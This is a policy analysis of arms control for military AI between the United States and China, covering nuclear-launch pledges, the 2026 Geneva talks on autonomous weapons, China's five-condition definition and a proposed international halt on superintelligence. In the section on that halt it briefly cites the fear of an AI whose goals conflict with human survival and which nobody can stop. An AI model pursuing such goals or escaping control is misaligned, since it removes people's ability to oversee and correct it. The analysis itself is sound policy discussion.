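Scharre and Horowitz suggested a direct limit on weapons, under which nuclear-armed states would agree not to put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed submarine, bomber or other launch platform meant to return. The ban would not cover missiles and torpedoes, which have always been uncrewed. The crew of a submarine or bomber can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or an intruder takes over the communications, a last check that uncrewed platforms lack.

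The ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed platforms looked feasible in 2021 because, as far as Scharre and Horowitz knew, no state had deployed one. American officers had also spoken against fielding them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he liked having a "man in the loop" on the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. States that fear losing their arsenal in a surprise attack have the strongest military reason to refuse the ban, because a drone that can hide at sea for months might guarantee that they could retaliate. Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

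Jiang would introduce the ban in stages. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would next consult other countries about a worldwide ban, and then discuss a treaty against "autonomous delivery vehicles carrying nuclear weapons". That wording would need revision, because ballistic missiles also steer themselves to their targets. Scharre and Horowitz's distinction between vehicles that return and those that do not would solve most of the problem, although Russia could argue that its underwater drone is a large torpedo.

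The United States and China would give up little under such a ban if neither wants these weapons. The ban would be useful because it would rule them out before either country's navy or air force has built a program around them.

### Rules that bind nobody

Supporters of safeguards can build on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI in accordance with international law and to take precautions against unintended bias, accidents and escalation. China has not endorsed it, though Stokes and Remler count 54 countries besides the United States that have.

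In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), Stokes, Scharre and their CNAS colleague Josh Wallin argue that accidents with military AI are in nobody's interest. They want Washington to build on the declaration by sharing ways to make sure that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed. But Scharre and Horowitz had pointed out earlier that better testing also gives an adversary more effective weapons. An American admiral might reasonably want Chinese drones to be reliable in peacetime but not in a war.

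The other main set of rules comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, describes how great-power support has shrunk with each meeting. The United States and China both endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. Neither endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

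Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That may explain some absences, but not China's. The Chinese delegation promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI at the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

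The two powers turned down a very mild document. REAIM (2026) invites states to share information about their policies and to consider visits to each other's facilities and arrangements for crisis communication, all "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". It says that decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it, but lets the "nature and degree" of human involvement depend on circumstances. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, which RSIS notes the document leaves out.

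Commitments this loose let governments claim progress while they keep building military AI. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, makes a similar complaint in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) about the promise to keep a human in the loop on nuclear launches. He argues that the principle is necessary but "insufficient" because nobody has agreed on definitions, rules or accountability. Meanwhile, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems.

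Advocates of small steps accept part of this criticism. Scharre and Horowitz write that a statement that clearly contradicts a state's actions can undermine the norm it was meant to support. They also warn that a broad code of conduct might reduce momentum for deeper cooperation. Stokes and Remler are less worried, and see a benefit even if China walked out of the talks, because Washington would look responsible. But a government that enters talks partly to look responsible has an incentive to do only what is needed to look that way.

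The objection has more force against declarations of principle than against practical measures. Without inspecting any software, a government can tell whether its rival gave notice of a deployment or answered the hotline. There is no comparable test for "responsible use," which is a good reason to put notification, rules for encounters and regular hotline drills ahead of another joint statement.

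### How safeguards might turn into limits

Supporters often describe small steps as preparation for something stronger, but they are vague about how one would lead to the other. Sun, in the exchange that Sisson led, says that technical agreements will remain fragile without political trust. Sun wants the major powers to agree on which military uses of AI are strictly off limits, give notice of deployments, and run joint crisis simulations. Sun believes that over time such efforts "could lay the groundwork for binding arrangements". Sisson hopes that the work will be ready "when the time is right". Neither sets a deadline or says what would show that the time had come.

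Godek and Elmgren say a dialogue is more likely to last if it meets regularly, keeps a narrow scope and has some practical or strategic value for both sides. These conditions do more to explain how a dialogue survives than how it grows, and one that stays narrow enough to survive may never get to discussing limits on military AI.

The most concrete path to a treaty starts with nuclear weapons. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin propose that Trump and Xi bring other nuclear powers into the Lima statement, since Britain and France have already issued similar statements, and tell their officials to work out "implementation and verification". Jiang proposes a staged ban on nuclear-armed drones that would explicitly end with a treaty. Scharre and Horowitz suggest two reasons why these cases are easier than others. States can more readily give up a weapon that nobody has deployed, and a state that wants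 to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons may not need proof that its rival is doing the same.

Those conditions hold for nuclear launch decisions and probably for nuclear-armed drones, but not for conventional autonomous weapons or targeting software, which both militaries are already buying and neither wants to give up. For these, safeguards could become limits only if a serious accident or a long run of successful cooperation changed what the two governments want. Waiting for that change makes a later ban harder, because each new system that enters service has commanders and manufacturers who support it and money committed to it.

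## The case for binding limits

Advocates of a treaty think governments should negotiate now, before autonomous weapons become too common to restrict. They consider voluntary promises too weak, because a government can drop one at the start of a war, just when it would matter. Many governments and the Red Cross want a treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of American researchers has drafted a broader agreement, in which the United States and China would lead the world in halting the development of the most capable AI.

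### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, set out the best-known design for a treaty on autonomous weapons. States would ban those that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and regulate the rest. Armies could use the permitted weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, only away from civilians, and only within limits on area, duration and scale. A person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

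Under these rules, a drone that hunts soldiers by their body heat would be illegal. So would a weapon that keeps changing how it picks targets after launch, because nobody could predict what it would attack. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal. The Israeli Harpy drone is a harder case, since it may search for hours and its operators cannot know who will be standing beside the radar it finds. An army could probably use the Harpy, but only over a small area, for a short time, and where it expected no civilians.

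Many governments say they support this "two-tier approach" but disagree about what belongs in the first tier. Some would ban only weapons that could never be used lawfully under the existing laws of war, which would add little because those laws already forbid them. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would be a new rule, because an army may now lawfully let a machine attack enemy soldiers if the machine can reliably tell them from civilians and from soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.

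The moral argument for a ban is that a person should bear the decision to kill another person. Egypt's representative told a UN committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and revenge, so a well-designed machine might kill fewer civilians. His argument is about how many people die, so it will not persuade someone who thinks a machine should not choose to kill even an enemy soldier.

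The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgments before knowing the exact target, time and place. If the weapon then kills civilians, a court may find that neither the commander nor the programmer intended or foresaw the deaths. Opponents of a treaty reply that existing law already holds commanders responsible for the weapons they launch. That is true of a commander who sends such a weapon into a crowded town, but much less clear if the software fails unexpectedly. Limiting the area and duration of the weapon's use would make its behavior easier to foresee.

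Supporters also make a security argument. A 2025 UN resolution warned of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. This argument is the most likely to appeal to Washington and Beijing because it concerns their own safety, but it also depends most on the other side's compliance. A moral objection to using a weapon applies whatever the enemy does, but a government that gives up the weapon to prevent an arms race gains nothing if the enemy keeps building it.

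### Thirteen years of talks

The parties to the CCW decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met in May 2014. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has run the talks. In 2019 it produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles. In 2023 the parties told it to draft "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiations based on the group's draft. A year later the group's 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

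All CCW decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. The parties last banned a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people.

Supporters of a treaty have therefore also used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In November 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The full Assembly passed the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and neither the United States nor China voted against it. That resolution led to talks in New York in May 2025 that were open to countries outside the CCW. Representatives of 96 states attended.

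The United States then changed sides. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea, and China abstained. Advocates of binding limits can fairly cite the reversal as what a treaty is meant to prevent, since a change of administration was enough to undo a political position.

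In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution in committee, up from 156 the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals overstate the demand for a treaty, because the 2025 text only asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and a government could vote for that without wanting binding rules.

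The Assembly also voted in December 2025, by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, to demand human "control and oversight" over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, but China did not. The resolution covered the whole command network, not only the launch decision that Biden and Xi addressed at Lima. The American vote is therefore compatible with Lima, but it suggests that the United States would resist a treaty that went much further than Lima did.

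### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. On October 22, an Irish-led group of 50 states had asked the conference to let an expert group negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. A bloc of seven countries, including Ireland, Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

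*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), written for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, however, delegates had put all the proposal's main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Under another draft sentence, the new document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

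On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. That evening the pro-treaty majority weakened the wording to win over Russia and the United States. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with no such presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

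The conference ended on November 21. Under the final text, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the group finishes drafting, according to the legal news site Jurist.

The change of verb matters less than it may seem. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that treaty five years later. But that committee was told from the start to write a convention, whereas the Geneva group has no such instruction and its mandate doesn't require the result to prohibit anything.

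Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that proposal, saying that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold blames the two governments more equally. Russia's conduct may have spared Washington from deciding whether to block a treaty alone.

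Other governments were also reluctant. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey wanted a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. Perhaps those two wanted talks to begin but preferred a non-binding result.

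China was among the countries that said they supported a new protocol or would accept one. This position went further than its abstentions in New York, but Beijing risked little by taking it while Russia and the United States were objecting. China has also defined autonomous weapons so narrowly in the past that a ban based on that definition might not affect any weapon it plans to build.

UN and Swiss officials defended the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The conference kept all the major military powers in the same talks, but any of them can still veto a treaty in 2028.

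Bessent described the Shenzhen promise on CNBC that Friday. American diplomats in Geneva also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control, but were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

### Halting the most capable AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting which AI anyone can build, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict how armies use AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

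Their main reason is the fear that developers will create a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival and that nobody will be able to stop it. They also list military dangers, such as AI that undermines nuclear deterrence or makes a first strike tempting, and they note that a halt would reduce these too.

There is also a military argument for the same agreement. Armed forces can use a general-purpose model for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks as easily as a company can use it for office work. If military and civilian uses cannot be separated, the only way to keep much stronger AI out of war is to stop everyone from creating it. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from the same fact that arms control cannot work. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors examine how developers train a model rather than the finished product. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive,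 specialized chips, and the model's purpose would not matter under their plan.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states could join the council later, and as many countries as possible would accept the rules. The limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training with less than 10²² would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train.

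To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors access to the buildings that house them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A hidden cluster of that size could reach the lower limit in a week or two and so evade the approval rule, but it would need years to reach the upper limit and could not easily produce a leading model.

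The draft would also restrict research, which is probably its most controversial feature. As methods improve, developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of ability. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one about 240 times larger does today. The agreement would therefore forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose monitoring them through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.

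Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The paper compares this with past interventions against violations of arms control agreements. Some of those interventions were military, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Sabotage or an air strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that limits on military AI are supposed to prevent.

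The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead, cost the industry money and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. These first steps would look much like the limited safeguards that Stokes, Remler and others propose, but the goal is far more ambitious.

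The draft also has a timing problem, because it mainly limits training and leaves existing models in use. Its authors warn that once developers have trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures. Developers have released much stronger models since November 2025, and an agreement signed now would let both militaries keep them.

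### What each proposal would leave untouched

Neither proposal would do much to limit decision-support systems. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, a treaty on autonomous weapons does not apply, even if the approval takes only a moment.

Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Guardian reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny. The US military reportedly wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers divided that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Most of the Geneva debate, however, has been about weapons that need no human approval.

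A weapons treaty would also leave out AI agents that break into computer networks, as well as most of the software that supports nuclear command. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so even a strong protocol under it would not make the Lima statement legally binding.

The agreement on advanced AI has almost the opposite gaps. It could prevent future models from becoming much better at cyberattacks or at planning a war, but it would allow a drone that finds and kills people on its own. The image-recognition software for such a drone usually takes far less computing than the lower limit of 10²² operations. The draft also protects narrow, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, and much of the software that steers a car around obstacles could also steer a weapon. A government that wanted to limit all military uses of AI would need both agreements and additional rules for targeting.

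### A treaty without the great powers

After the conference in Geneva, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to do so outside the CCW. They could start negotiations through the General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough, or hold their own conference. The United States, Russia and possibly China would then stay away, and they would not be bound by a treaty they had not joined.

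Supporters answer that a treaty can restrain countries that never join, and often cite the landmine treaty as proof. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, a NATO member that had joined might refuse to let American forces launch banned weapons from its territory, so the Pentagon would have to plan operations without them. Manufacturers in member states would stop selling the weapons, and some investors would avoid companies elsewhere that made them. A general who used such a weapon would face more criticism if most of the world had made it illegal.

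Skeptics answer that a treaty like this would mostly bind countries that were never going to build the most dangerous systems. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. Several countries were reportedly planning to leave the landmine treaty, which suggests even members may abandon a humanitarian ban when they feel threatened.

The skeptics have the better argument about a war between the United States and China. Japan and South Korea, the American allies most likely to matter in such a war, both resisted binding rules in Geneva and would probably not join. Beijing also relies far less on allies than Washington does, so alliance pressure would affect Washington much more, and American opponents could call the treaty one-sided. Elsewhere, the treaty might still slow exports and keep many smaller armies from buying weapons that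 target people. It would also give Washington and Beijing a finished text if they later changed their minds.

An agreement on the most capable AI would need both the United States and China from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years. Russia matters less, because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

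Russia's veto also applies only inside the CCW, so the outcome in Geneva does not prevent the United States and China from concluding their own treaty on autonomous weapons. American planners would object that Russia could still use the banned weapons against NATO, and each side would want to be able to leave if a third country gained an advantage.

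## What China says it wants

Of the United States, Russia and China, only China says it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its delegation to the CCW endorsed a binding protocol in 2016, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, 2016). But the ban China has since described would cover almost no weapon an army would want to use, and China has set conditions for starting negotiations.

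### From a ban on use to five conditions

In April 2018, the Chinese delegation in Geneva called for a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but stressed that the ban would not cover developing them. Such a ban would allow a country to design, test and stockpile the weapons in peacetime, and its enemies would have only its promise not to use them. China often cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol prohibits using or transferring the lasers but does not mention developing them.

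That year, China also said a weapon must have five features to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, according to a forum post titled *China's position on autonomous weapons*.

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader document, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It covers all military AI and deals with strategy, ethics and research as well as weapons. When the disarmament ambassador Li Song presented it in Geneva, he said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. The phrase has come up repeatedly since and is obviously aimed at the United States.

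China's most precise statement of its position is still its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. The Red Cross and many governments also favor a two-tier approach, but China draws the line in a very different place. China would ban a weapon only if it met all five conditions from 2018.

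Suppose an army sends a drone to a stretch of coast with orders to destroy any armored vehicle it finds in the next two hours. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so the drone has no link to its operators. The table shows which of China's conditions this drone and an ordinary anti-personnel mine would each meet.

| Condition | Meaning | Drone | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
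| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Yes | Yes |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims whatever the situation or target | No | Yes |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and outgrows human expectations | No | No |

The ban would not cover the drone, because it attacks only armored vehicles and its software stays fixed after launch. It still would not cover the drone if operators set it to attack soldiers, which the Red Cross would prohibit. The mine is not the kind of weapon China had in mind, but most countries have banned it for killing indiscriminately, and it too would fall outside China's ban because it does not meet the fifth condition. Adding an off switch would take almost any weapon outside the ban. The few weapons still banned would be of little use to a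 commander, who could not aim them, recall them or predict what they would do next. The laws of war already forbid weapons that nobody can direct at a military target.

Other delegations noticed how strict the test was. Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality would leave room for autonomous weapons that injure without killing, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. The newsletter describes the five features as a package.

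The weapons China considers acceptable may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they remain "always under human control". A person must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war, but nobody has to approve each attack. Each country would choose its own safeguards for these weapons according to its "national situation", so few rules would apply to every country.

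At Shenzhen, Xi used nearly the same words, saying AI should always remain "under human control". If he meant what his diplomats meant in 2022, a weapon that picks its own targets would meet that standard as long as someone could switch it off. That may be compatible with Bessent's promise to involve humans in military decisions, but it would be a much weaker rule than most Americans would expect from the phrase "human control".

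The drone without a radio link is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's scheme. It lacks two of the features of an unacceptable weapon, but it isn't acceptable either because nobody can suspend it. China could close this gap by agreeing to ban any weapon that humans cannot stop, but so far it has not proposed that.

### What China said in 2025 and 2026

Beijing's recent papers add little about weapons. In April 2025 Beijing sent the UN a paper on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The paper urges major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and says weapons must be under human control. It also recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, with each country writing its own laws. China's November CCW paper, *Working paper* (2025), spends more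 space on clearing landmines than on AI. Neither these papers nor the 2022 paper proposes inspections.

In October 2025 China told a UN committee that it supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on how to define the weapons it would cover and on the scope of the rules (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025).

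The CCW's experts met the first of those conditions in September 2026, when they agreed on a text describing lethal autonomous weapons. China's response was friendly but vague. On September 7 its delegate favored new rules for emerging technologies and a balance between security and humanitarian concerns, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day, Austria, South Africa and Switzerland called for negotiations, while Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The Chinese delegate spoke for less than a minute and did not ask for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The delegate welcomed the experts' report and hoped that the November conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations transcript.

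According to Bot Mutiny, China went further only at the November conference, where it said that it supported a new protocol or could accept one.

China's vocabulary is closer to the majority's than that of the United States. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). China has used the term for years, but in the 2022 paper it means little more than an off switch, so it commits China to less than it would a government that took it to mean approving each strike.

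### Why Chinese analysts are wary of a deal

China's suspicion of arms control predates the debate over military AI. In 1963 Beijing denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as a fraud to protect the superpowers' monopoly, a year before its own first test. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, long after it had built an arsenal. Many Chinese analysts see a similar trap in AI restrictions, because if both countries stopped while the United States was ahead, it would stay ahead.

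One objection to a treaty is that limits would freeze the American lead in AI. American opponents fear the reverse, that limits would help China catch up. Neither fear applies to a rule that a person must authorize certain attacks, so the worry about a frozen lead is a poor reason to reject limits on how militaries use AI.

Chinese commentators also question whether Washington wants common rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says the United States refused to sign the declaration in A Coruña because it wants to protect its lead in military AI and write rules with allies instead of China. China did not sign either, which makes it harder to present the refusal as American bad faith.

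Export controls make the distrust worse. Chinese officials raised them at the 2024 Geneva talks, and they argue that a government trying to cut China off from advanced chips cannot credibly ask it for joint restraint. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, called at the UN for more multilateral arms control and more cooperation on the peaceful use of technology. When Chinese diplomats talk about "peaceful use", they are usually complaining about export controls. The 2022 paper makes the same link, warning that broad bans could infringe on countries' rights to peaceful technology. Beijing may therefore want relief on chips in return for military promises, a trade that McGuire and other supporters of the controls would reject.

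China's nuclear policy both supports and complicates an agreement. Since 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to absorb an attack before responding has little need for a machine that launches within minutes, so China would give up almost nothing by keeping a human in charge. But Chinese officials consider no-first-use the more important promise, and the United States has never made it. A human-control pledge lets the United States appear responsible while keeping the option of a first strike, since a human president would order it.

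Secrecy is another obstacle. Chinese strategists have long argued that openness favors the stronger side, because a country with a small arsenal relies partly on its enemy's uncertainty about where the weapons are and how they work. Serious talks about human control would quickly raise questions about China's warning radars, its communications and the role of software in both.

The Communist Party has its own reason to keep autonomous weapons under control. Its first rule for the People's Liberation Army is that "the Party commands the gun," and political officers serve alongside commanders to enforce it. A weapon that started a fight without orders would violate that rule. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study and found that defense experts also worried about poor data and unreliable systems.

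This motive could also make military AI more attractive. In 2023 Xi replaced the top two officers of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based nuclear missiles, and he has since purged many more generals. A leader who distrusts his officers might prefer software that does exactly what headquarters tells it. Even then, headquarters would want to be able to stop the software, so the Party likely cares more about central control than about having a human at the front make the decision.

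### The year before Lima

American officials wanted a joint statement on nuclear weapons well before China agreed to one in November 2024. Press reports ahead of the California summit in November 2023 predicted a pledge on AI in nuclear command and in drones, but Biden and Xi agreed only to hold talks. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

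Beijing has not explained the delay in detail. The nuclear dispute is a more likely cause than any objection to the principle, which the Party has good reasons to accept. In July 2024, China proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers negotiate a no-first-use treaty. That same month, it suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest arms sales to Taiwan. A separate promise about AI would have given Washington something it wanted while China was boycotting those talks to punish it.

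Chinese officials may also have worried that Americans would ask how a human-control pledge applied to China's missile launch system. The Pentagon believes that China is building the means to launch its missiles once it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to decide, and they would depend heavily on automated warning. At Lima they avoided the question because the statement had no definitions and Biden was about to leave office. The timing suggests that Beijing became willing to sign once the promise would require little of it, though this is an inference from events and no Chinese official has confirmed it.

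### Caution or delay?

Some observers take the Chinese position as sincere caution. They think the government fears uncontrolled machines but distrusts any rule it did not help write. China has supported a binding treaty for ten years, under three American presidents with very different policies. It usually abstains when Russia votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. When the General Assembly demanded human control over AI in nuclear command in 2025, the United States voted against the resolution and China did not. Beijing also asked for an agreed description of the weapons before negotiations, and after the experts produced that description, it moved toward accepting a protocol.

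The other reading is that China uses the language of restraint to delay real limits. Gerald Mako argues this in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. Mako calls China's position "comfortable" because the five conditions leave out a wide range of autonomous weapons, many of which China is developing, and China's insistence on waiting until conditions are mature postpones even this narrow ban. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons for compliance with the laws of war, but China reveals almost nothing about these reviews. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from India's Takshashila Institution, had already interpreted China's 2021 paper as an effort to look responsible.

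The events of April 2018 also fit this reading. The American researcher Elsa Kania pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day the Chinese delegation proposed its ban on use. The two announcements were consistent, because the proposed ban did not cover development.

Some of this evidence counts against other governments too. Mako concedes that the other major powers are just as secretive about their weapons, and the United States has opposed a treaty more openly than China has. Mako also predicted in March that Chinese delegates would repeat familiar themes all year. The prediction held in September but less so in November, when China said it could accept a protocol.

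The case that China is stalling is stronger on conventional weapons, because the five conditions have no plausible purpose other than to keep the ban narrow. China has not loosened them in eight years, though uncertainty about new technology could explain some of its caution in 2018. It seems more sincere about human control of nuclear launch decisions, which serves the Party's interests whatever the United States does. China may sincerely want to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war while also wanting to keep its autonomous drones.

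China's next moves in Geneva should reveal more than its past statements. The CCW's experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. If China offered to ban any weapon that humans cannot stop, even if it didn't meet the other four conditions, it would be giving up something useful, because drones without a radio link are valuable wherever an enemy is jamming. If China insisted on all five conditions, or set a new precondition now that the experts have agreed on a description, that would support Mako's view. Chinese arguments for prohibitions would be especially revealing after Russia and the United States had stopped objecting, because China could no longer count on them to block the result.

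Beijing could also show its intentions without waiting for Geneva. It has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and it could issue one without revealing how any weapon works. It could put Bessent's formula about military decisions into an official Chinese text, or send officers to discuss what the Lima statement requires of warning systems. The hardest test would come with the next large American arms sale to Taiwan. China responded to one in 2024 by suspending nuclear talks. If Beijing saw talks on military AI as protection against an accidental war, it would have good reason to continue them despite the sale.

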